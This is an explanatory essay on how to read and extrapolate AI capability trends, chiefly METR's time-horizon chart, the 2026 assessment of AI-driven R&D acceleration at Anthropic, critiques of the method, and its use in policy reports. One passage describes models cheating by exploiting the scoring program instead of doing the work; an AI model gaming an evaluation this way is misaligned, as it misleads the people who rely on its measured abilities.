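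Several models together can reveal a ceiling sooner, because an S-curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start. The rate is r × (1 − H/K), where r is the initial rate, H is the current horizon and K is the ceiling, so by the halfway point horizons are doubling at half the original rate. METR's doubling times have shortened since 2019, whereas a single S-curve would lengthen them. When METR tried to fit an S-curve, the inflection point came out far in the future.

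The confidence interval around a forecast usually leaves out uncertainty about which curve to fit. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. That interval is wide even though it doesn't account for anything that might change the trend.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's own data, using the horizons of the 15 models METR had counted as frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. If they were right, horizons were already gaining fewer hours per year by the time the paper came out.

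Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, so the evidence for a slowdown was thin. The result also depended on Ge and colleagues' choice to minimise the squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR had fitted its line to their logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts eight minutes for a model whose horizon is four minutes, and 176 minutes for one whose horizon is 160. The second miss counts 16 times as much as the first in squared minutes, but the first counts about 50 times as much as the second in squared logarithms. A curve fitted to the raw horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models.

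By this measure, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the size of the horizons suggests, the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves are not directly comparable because each minimises a different kind of error. Logarithmic error seems the better choice here, since METR's uncertainty is a factor of about two whether the horizon is four minutes or two hours. An 18-minute miss therefore matters far more for GPT-4 than for GPT-5, where it means little.

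Later models were stronger evidence against the S-curve than any argument about fitting. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which puts the ceiling at roughly four and a half hours or less. METR's January update raised GPT-5's horizon to about three hours, which would raise the ceiling to about six. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but its confidence interval began at 5 hours, so it might just have fitted under the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview is harder to fit under it, because it reached three to four hours even at the stricter 80% success rate.

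Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people saw too early, ahead of official projections for solar power and birth rates. Every real-world exponential has to flatten eventually, but this doesn't mean it is flattening when somebody analyses it.

That verdict is a little unfair, since Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also called continued exponential growth plausible. But in their abstract they go further and argue that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods, so it is understandable that some readers remembered the June 2025 date.

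Their second model has held up better. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × b(t) × (1 + γ₂ × q(t))

Here b is the ability of the basic language model and q is the contribution of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each matters, and q counts only for models with that training. Both b and q follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues estimated that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

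In this model, a new technology has no effect on the horizon at first, then multiplies it during a burst of improvement, and then levels off. If the next technology arrives as the last one fades, the bursts can add up to what looks like a single exponential. Astral Codex Ten's chart of airspeed records shows a similar pattern. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then ramjets, until nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. Ge and colleagues also prove that in a simplified version, with any number of S-curves multiplied together and evenly spaced inflection points, growth is exponential before the first inflection point, slows as one technology after another flattens, and stops after the last.

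The scores in the paper can't establish that the two technologies follow S-curves. The two-part model has an error of 204 with S-curves and 2,875 with exponentials. But the exponential version includes METR's plain exponential, which has an error of 340, as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it should be able to do at least as well. It did much worse, presumably because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks and then scored it on the horizons.

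METR's line fits the logarithms of past horizons very well, with an R² of 0.98, but a series of separate breakthroughs could produce the same line. If so, anyone who extends it assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving about as often as they have since 2019. That may be reasonable, but 15 data points can't show how many breakthroughs are left. Forecasts of a slowdown and forecasts of ever-faster growth have the same weakness.

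### When each doubling is quicker than the last

The argument for superexponential growth is that a system able to do any task a person can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system will ever exist, the horizon must go from hours to infinity in a finite time, which is impossible with a constant doubling time. Kwa considers this a good argument that growth will eventually become superexponential, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply that will happen.

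A simple version has one extra number. Let the first doubling take d months and each later one take q times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, the total time approaches d / (1 − q) as the number of doublings grows. With d at four months and q at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Every row of the table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling time of four months.

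| Each doubling takes | Time to 128 hours | Time to about 2,000 hours (a working year) | Time to about 2 million hours (a thousand working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | 11 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| As long as the last | 12 months | 28 months | 5.7 years |
| 10% more than the last | 13 months | 38 months | 13.5 years |

After three doublings, the rows are only about a month apart. METR's usual error is a factor of two, which equals one doubling, or four months here, so a forecaster could hardly distinguish the rows with a year of new measurements. The forecaster therefore has to choose q largely by argument, and most of the long-range forecast depends on that choice.

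In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, the number that plays this role is called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". According to Kwa, changing it can move the date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for setting it. Two people using the same model, data points and definition of an automated coder could therefore get dates 22 years apart. When somebody quotes a date from such a model, it helps to know how far the date moves when this setting changes.

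### A break at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling might take less time than the last, so a recent break in the trend would matter more than an ordinary fast year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, looked for such a break in Anthropic's internal data. It measured capability with AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

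The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for noise in the scores, but the choice of analysis matters about as much. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers treat the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other companies. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, so the steepest part of the line is based on systems that outsiders can't test.

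One company's curve can also steepen for reasons that have little to do with the frontier. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. This would help explain why the estimate drops when the data include other companies' models. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has since published its own analysis, which found only a small increase in pace on a similar measure.

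It is also unclear what kind of break this was. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists several readings of the result, including a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks, and models that have improved more on the tests than at other work. Zvi thinks the public models alone could support a case for a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

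A jump and a change of slope can fit one year of data equally well and lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year, about the pace of the frontier on Epoch's index, and that AECI uses the same units. A year of growth at 1.9 times that pace adds 28.5 points. The next year adds another 28.5 if the slope has changed, but only 15 if the company made a one-time jump of 13.5 points on top of its usual progress. Using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points, task length would grow about 50-fold in that second year if the slope has changed and eightfold if the jump was a one-time gain.

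### What caused the faster pace

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause it. They also considered more ordinary explanations, such as a hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that these might have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted.

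Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a July note, METR (2026) had already listed reasons why code output can mislead. AI may write longer code than the job needs, or people may use it to produce code they would not have bothered to write before.

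A formula helps to connect the two kinds of figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If C stays on its old path, labour has to become about 3.2 times as productive to speed up progress 1.9-fold. A twelvefold gain in productivity would speed up progress almost fourfold, which is more than METR's upper estimates. So the polls can't be literally right unless something else is slowing the company's progress.

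Tadepalli argues that C would not stay on its old path, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power both grow by a factor of 1.9 relative to the old trend, progress also speeds up by a factor of 1.9. AI then supplies 55% of the gain, measured by the exponents. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because training a model and running experiments are separate uses of computing power.

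But the word "share" is ambiguous when the effects of two causes multiply. In the same example, progress without the AI help would have been 1.33 times as fast as before, so removing AI takes away 63% of the extra speed. Without the additional computing power, progress would have been 1.42 times as fast, so removing that takes away 53%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. And if Anthropic bought the computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably credit AI with the gains from both.

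According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an employee of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, mentions sceptics who think that Anthropic's capabilities are following its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. If they are right, each step costs the company more than the last, and the acceleration will last only as long as the company can fund it.

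Outsiders can't do much to settle this because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Full publication might not settle the argument either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

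The cause matters for Anthropic's own safety rules as well as for forecasts. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress has to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and Anthropic has to be able to plausibly attribute the speedup to AI automating the work rather than to computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Imas and Garicano's explanation accounts for most of the gain, the same measured pace might not meet it.

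She also works out that if the acceleration compounds, with each gain in capability making the next one faster, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The q in the earlier table describes this compounding, and a single year of faster growth provides very little information about it.

### How long to trust a trend

For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we have no cause to think that we are looking at a special moment, near the very beginning or the very end. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it changes within the next x years is

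x / (a + x)

The trend in AI progress since 2019 has lasted about seven years, so the median estimate is that it will last another seven, and the chance that it changes within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

Lindy's law still depends on the choice of window. The faster pace since 2024 is about three years old, which gives a 40% chance of a change within two years. The pace that METR found at Anthropic is about one year old, which gives a 67% chance. So a forecaster can use the rule to defend the slow trend since 2019 and to doubt the fast one since 2025. The rule also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down.

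Astral Codex Ten treats this as a fallback. When people understand a process, they can predict it better by reasoning from its causes, as epidemiologists do when they know how quickly a disease spreads and how many people it can still infect. The commentary in *METR Time Horizons* gives a modest example from AI, predicting that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Suppose total computing power grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 28-fold a year. After that its share can at most double, so its growth has to fall back towards fourfold, a slowdown that a curve fitted to the first two years would not predict.

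Reasoning from causes can also lead forecasters to expect a limit on self-improvement. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Below that strength, AI still speeds up research, but each improvement contributes too little to produce the next one at the same speed. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

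His caution is justified, because people who reason from causes have to know which cause will run out first. METR's researchers saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information, and they said they were not confident in it. They had far better access than almost anyone else who makes such forecasts.

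The rival explanations for Anthropic's pace lead to different predictions. If the company's spending on experiments grows more slowly in 2027 and the faster pace continues, Imas and Garicano's explanation becomes less plausible. If the pace drops back as spending growth slows, METR's 80% becomes less plausible. Outsiders could check this with two numbers a year from Anthropic, one for capability and one for the computing power its researchers use.

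## How the METR time-horizon chart has been misread

METR's time-horizon chart has "escaped containment" from Silicon Valley and reached much broader audiences, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told The Indian Express. According to Newsroom America, a November 2026 explainer in MIT Technology Review says that people often misinterpret the chart because its measures are so complex. Thomas Kwa, one of the chart's main creators, writes in a January 2026 note for METR that he still believes the core results, but that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions he doesn't think the evidence fully supports.

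Nobody has counted how common each misreading is. The known examples come from news stories, social media posts and essays by critics, who pick out the bad ones. Two accounts of the 2025 debate differ on how widespread misreading was. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* claimed that people had "widely misinterpreted" METR's study as confirming that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, mentioned only "some people" on Twitter who took the study to mean that AI could do most things a human can do in an hour. To find out which account was closer, a researcher would have to compare a random sample of posts and articles about the chart with METR's definitions.

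### Hours of human work at even odds

A time horizon measures human labour. The first misconception on Kwa's list is that it measures how long an AI can work independently. A long horizon also doesn't mean people can leave the AI alone with the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own researchers, reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

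People also treat the horizon as the length of task they can safely hand over to an AI. Ho shows how quickly the horizon shrinks when the AI has to be more reliable. In spring 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Extending METR's success curve to 99% gives a horizon of less than a minute. Kwa says some tasks are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to spot.

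METR's data can't show how long a task an AI can do with 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, and METR's original set had only about 170 tasks in total. The 300 probably comes from the statistical rule of thumb that if a model succeeds at all of n tasks, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tasks. Errors would also have to affect far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

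Even so, a 50% success rate can be very useful if people can check the results cheaply. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the person does the task from scratch whenever the AI fails, the average time needed is

c + (1 − p) × T

which is less than T whenever c is less than p × T. With an eight-hour task, a 50% success rate and one hour of checking, the person spends five hours on average instead of eight. If checking takes four hours, the AI saves nothing.

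Ho notes that the people METR timed also succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks. But many of their failures had causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom and interruptions, so their success rate doesn't show that a model with a one-hour horizon is as reliable as a skilled person.

### Dots without their error bars

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon attracted far more attention than its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's staff tried to correct this. One of them, David Rein, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee).

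Kwa's earlier example is Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing a random selection of its tasks and recalculating the horizon, so the intervals show how much the result depends on which tasks were in the test.

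Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But Kwa still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for longer time horizons, but differences that small would be a poor basis for judging which company is ahead.

### Software is not all work

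AI has automated little of what people can do in an hour, though METR's chart might suggest otherwise. Ho thinks the main reason for the mismatch is that METR measured mostly software tasks. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. The best AI systems in spring 2025 scored a little over 40%, although their software time horizon was already around an hour. AI systems have since scored far higher, but the example shows that the software horizon was a poor guide to other work at the time.

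When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes.

A chart of the wrong task can also make AI look far too capable. Tamay Besiroglu, whom Ho cites, points out that a similar analysis of chess would have given early-1990s computers time horizons of hours or days. Some researchers in earlier decades saw chess as a step towards general intelligence. Software may be a better guide, because AI companies use it to build AI, but METR's chart can't establish that.

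Real tasks also require background knowledge that METR deliberately designs its tasks not to need. Ho looked through emails he had received and asked why AI hadn't written them. Language models could produce the text in seconds, but they lacked information about earlier conversations or the sender's preferences. Most months-long projects at work also involve other people, while none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a human. Kwa therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do someone's job for three years without help, or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

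This makes it hard to get from the chart to a date for AGI. *METR time horizons now 10x year* suggests that AGI is about three years away at the current pace. That may be right, but it requires an assumption about what horizon would be enough and on which tasks. Second Thoughts treated the same study as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

### Twice the horizon is not twice the capability

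In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled in that time. If a doubled horizon meant that AI was twice as good, Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 12 hours, would be 180 times as good as GPT-4, with a horizon of four minutes, and it's hard to say what that would mean.

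Doubling the time horizon doesn't double automation either. An AI with a longer horizon may need people to step in half as often, but Kwa expects its failures to be more complicated and take longer to fix. Suppose an AI fails twice during a large job, and each failure takes up 30 minutes of a person's time. A better AI fails only once, but the person needs 50 minutes to work out what happened. Halving the number of failures has saved the person only ten minutes out of 60.

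Percentages on a benchmark are harder still to interpret, because they depend on how many easy and hard questions the test contains. Suppose model A can answer only easy questions, model B easy and medium ones, and model C all of them. The table shows their scores on three tests of 100 questions.

| Questions in the test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy, 20 medium, 20 hard | 60% | 80% | 100% |
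| 20 easy, 60 medium, 20 hard | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 20 easy, 20 medium, 60 hard | 20% | 40% | 100% |

The first test suggests steady progress, the second a slowdown and the third an acceleration, even though each row shows the same models. Only the models' order is consistent across the three tests. Lewis (2026) therefore argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can show which model is better, but not how much better.

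The importance of a gain can also depend on where it starts. Lewis gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success would be transformative and further gains would matter much less. A rise from 0% to 5% on a test of that ability could matter more than a rise from 5% to 50%.

Time horizons avoid part of this problem because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test, so the claim that the horizon doubled in seven months is clear. Lewis's objection applies when people treat that doubling time as the speed at which AI itself is improving.

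### How the top of the chart ran out

METR can only measure a model well if the test includes tasks that the model usually fails. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, Kwa warned that METR lacked tasks of more than two hours for testing future models. METR added longer tasks that month, but Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest ones.

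This explains why that model's interval is so lopsided. The 12-hour estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The model succeeded often enough to rule out a very short horizon, but it failed too few long tasks to rule out a very long one. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was plenty of room left if METR asked for 80% success instead of 50%. He has a point, since METR did publish an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. But both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa says that better results on very long tasks can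 even *lower* a model's 80% horizon, because they make the curve flatter. So the shortage of long tasks still partly affects the 80% figure.

Cheating causes another problem near the top of the chart, because METR has to decide how to count runs in which the model exploits the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose a model completes 40% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks without cheating, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 57% if it excludes those runs and 70% if it counts them as successes. With a typical success curve (b = 1), these rates correspond to horizons of about 11, 21 and 37 hours. Someone who sees only the dot on the chart can't tell how much this choice raised or lowered it.

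### What METR changed in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's measurements using longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

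Those numbers are plausible given the earlier ones. Going from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September implies a doubling time of four months. The small difference from 3.6 months is unimportant because the 12-hour estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

In his January note, Kwa said the original paper's most important results were the long-run trend and the date when it would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, which he gave as 2030. A time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would grow to 167 hours by spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and by the end of 2027 even at the old seven-month pace. So if the 40-hour estimate is roughly right, the original extrapolation put the date at least about two years too late.

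Faisal's headline repeats some old misreadings with a new number. "A week's worth of human work" leaves out the success rate and the kind of work. It also sounds like a week at a job, with meetings and changes of plan, but METR means a task that would take a person about 40 hours.

Newsroom America reports that METR also tested the models' judgement, and that they did much worse there. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

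This result matters because designing evaluations is part of AI research, so an AI that could take over all of AI research would have to be good at it. But being useful to METR's own staff is a high standard, and two kinds of task are a small sample of what researchers have to judge. The result supports the claim that there is a gap between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement, but METR would have to give the same tasks to later models to show whether the gap is closing.

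### Witkin and Marcus on the method

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further than Kwa's list of limitations and argues that the chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself acknowledges that they don't involve other agents, rarely carry a penalty for a single mistake, and take place in environments that change only when the AI acts. METR also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main result.

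The percentage score on messy tasks would have been a useful figure to put next to the horizon. But as a replacement it would have had the same weakness as any benchmark percentage, since a different selection of messy tasks would have given a different number. METR's new open-ended tasks partly answer Witkin's criticism, though METR didn't present them as a reply.

Witkin's second complaint is that models may have seen the answers during training. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR had taken from HCAST, a collection that supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks without solutions, leaving 14 with no obvious risk. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, however, wrote in their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph* that most of the problems were unpublished. The disagreement could arise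 because Witkin counted groups instead of individual tasks, and the groups may differ in size.

Public answers could make the trend look too steep. A model trained in 2025 has had more chances to see solutions from the internet than one trained in 2022, so newer models may score higher for reasons unrelated to ability. Kwa notes that AI companies can also train models on any kind of task that a program can mark, which makes it hard for METR to build such tasks without overestimating real-world performance.

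Witkin also objects to how METR timed people. METR had 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and recruited most participants through its employees' professional networks. It also paid them by the hour, which Witkin argues gave them a reason to work slowly.

The bonuses he describes make the incentive to work slowly less clear, because working slowly pays only for people who don't expect to finish first. People who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by that average. If the average is four hours and the rate is $75, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $675 ($225 in wages and $450 in bonuses), while someone who takes five hours earns $525 ($375 in wages and a $150 bonus).

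Ho mentions an opposite problem, which METR had already noticed. The payments also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, to move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR left failed attempts out of its timings. According to Kwa, its task lengths would have gone up if it had treated an attempt that failed after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. The errors therefore go in both directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

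Kwa accepts that few people attempted each task but says this hardly affects the trend. The tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, and adding random errors to the timings changed the results very little. That is a good answer to the complaint that too few people were timed, but it doesn't address the suspicion that models had been trained on the answers, which timing more people wouldn't resolve.

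In the 2025 essay, Marcus and Davis praised the care behind the tasks and the technical report, but complained that METR's blog and tweets had left out the report's qualifications. That isn't entirely fair to the blog. METR wrote in the original announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's, and that it was unclear what the trend meant for real-world impact.

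The 2026 essay adds that the chart can't show how models improved. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools, such as programs that run or verify code, rather than from larger models. METR tests each model together with its tools, so the chart can't separate gains from tools and gains from larger models. The difference matters more to someone asking whether building larger models will keep working than to an employer asking whether the system can do a task.

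Marcus mocks people who assume that the doublings will never stop, comparing them to someone who expects a baby to keep doubling in weight until it leaves for college. He is right that the doublings will stop, but we know when babies stop growing because billions of them have done it before, and we have no such record for AI. He predicts that Mythos will score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs an AI can complete. If he is right, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more would still fail at most of the jobs that people pay for online.

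### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam criticizes the gap between METR's scale and the 80% horizons he found in workplaces, which were 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He thinks this gap is growing and is already much larger than anyone allowed for.

The Google figure comes from a chart in the company's release of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the gap at Google is growing.

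OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) gives success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, which are the first two rows of the table. The other two rows come from putting those rates into METR's success formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
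| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes, even though he also adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and rounding in the published percentages alone could put the answer anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. But Naam's number is clearly in the right range.

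His claim about slow growth depends on which success rate he uses. In this calculation, the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. OpenAI's agents improved so much on long tasks that the fitted curve became flatter, the effect Kwa describes. To find out whether the agents really improved so little at 80%, we need success rates measured on short tasks rather than extrapolated from long ones.

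OpenAI and METR also define the length of a task differently. METR mostly times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long a human would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the same task could count as one hour at OpenAI and several hours at METR. According to the September post, an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

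The mix of tasks changes too. OpenAI's researchers now give agents more high-level work and longer tasks than they did at the start of the year. If they also delegate harder tasks of the same length, success rates will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Success rates also vary widely by kind of work, and a single horizon for "AI research" hides most of that variation. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

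To get a 33-fold gap, Naam also compared OpenAI's figure with an estimate from Epoch's capability index, not with a horizon that METR measured. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, only slightly more than the tenfold difference that can arise when an expert is faster than the people METR timed. But Mythos is older than the models OpenAI used in October, so the real gap is probably larger than 12-fold. At 50% success, the gap between METR's horizon of a working week and OpenAI's 2.2 hours is about 18-fold.

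Naam is probably right that the gap is growing. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, and one that doubles every five months grows a little over fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap at 50% success, measured as a ratio, would roughly double each year, even though the tasks agents can do inside OpenAI would also become about five times as long.

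## How officials and policy documents use growth curves

Officials who have to plan for AI often encounter a capability curve as a sentence in a report. Somebody else has already chosen the success rate, the tasks and the years, and may not have told them what those choices were. Published documents show which details were included, but not what a minister or civil servant understood, since a reader may skip the caveats or already know them from a private briefing.

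### Four documents and similar trends

The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, has the widest official backing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. Citing METR's trend, they report that AI systems could complete software tasks that take people 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months. If the trend continued, they expected AI systems to complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many workplaces and that METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, but they give no uncertainty range for the seven-month doubling time.

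The document's opening list of key developments is less precise than its later chapter. According to the list, AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. According to the later chapter, they fail about one time in five on tasks of that length. An official who reads only the opening page will think AI is reliable on such tasks.

The extrapolation soon looked too slow. Starting from 30 minutes in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes in August 2027. METR reported that horizon for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, 15 months earlier. In January, METR had published faster doubling times for recent years, probably too late for the report to include them.

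Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 rather than relying on a single trend line. The scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. If progress stalls, AI quickly does work that takes people hours, but unreliably. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If it continues, AI can complete many professional tasks that take a person a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a precedent, from the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960, to DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially.

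All four scenarios are considered plausible, but none has a probability. An official can therefore test a plan against each but can't tell how much money to spend preparing for any of them. The closest substitute for those probabilities is a pilot survey that asked whether six years of AI progress could soon happen in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

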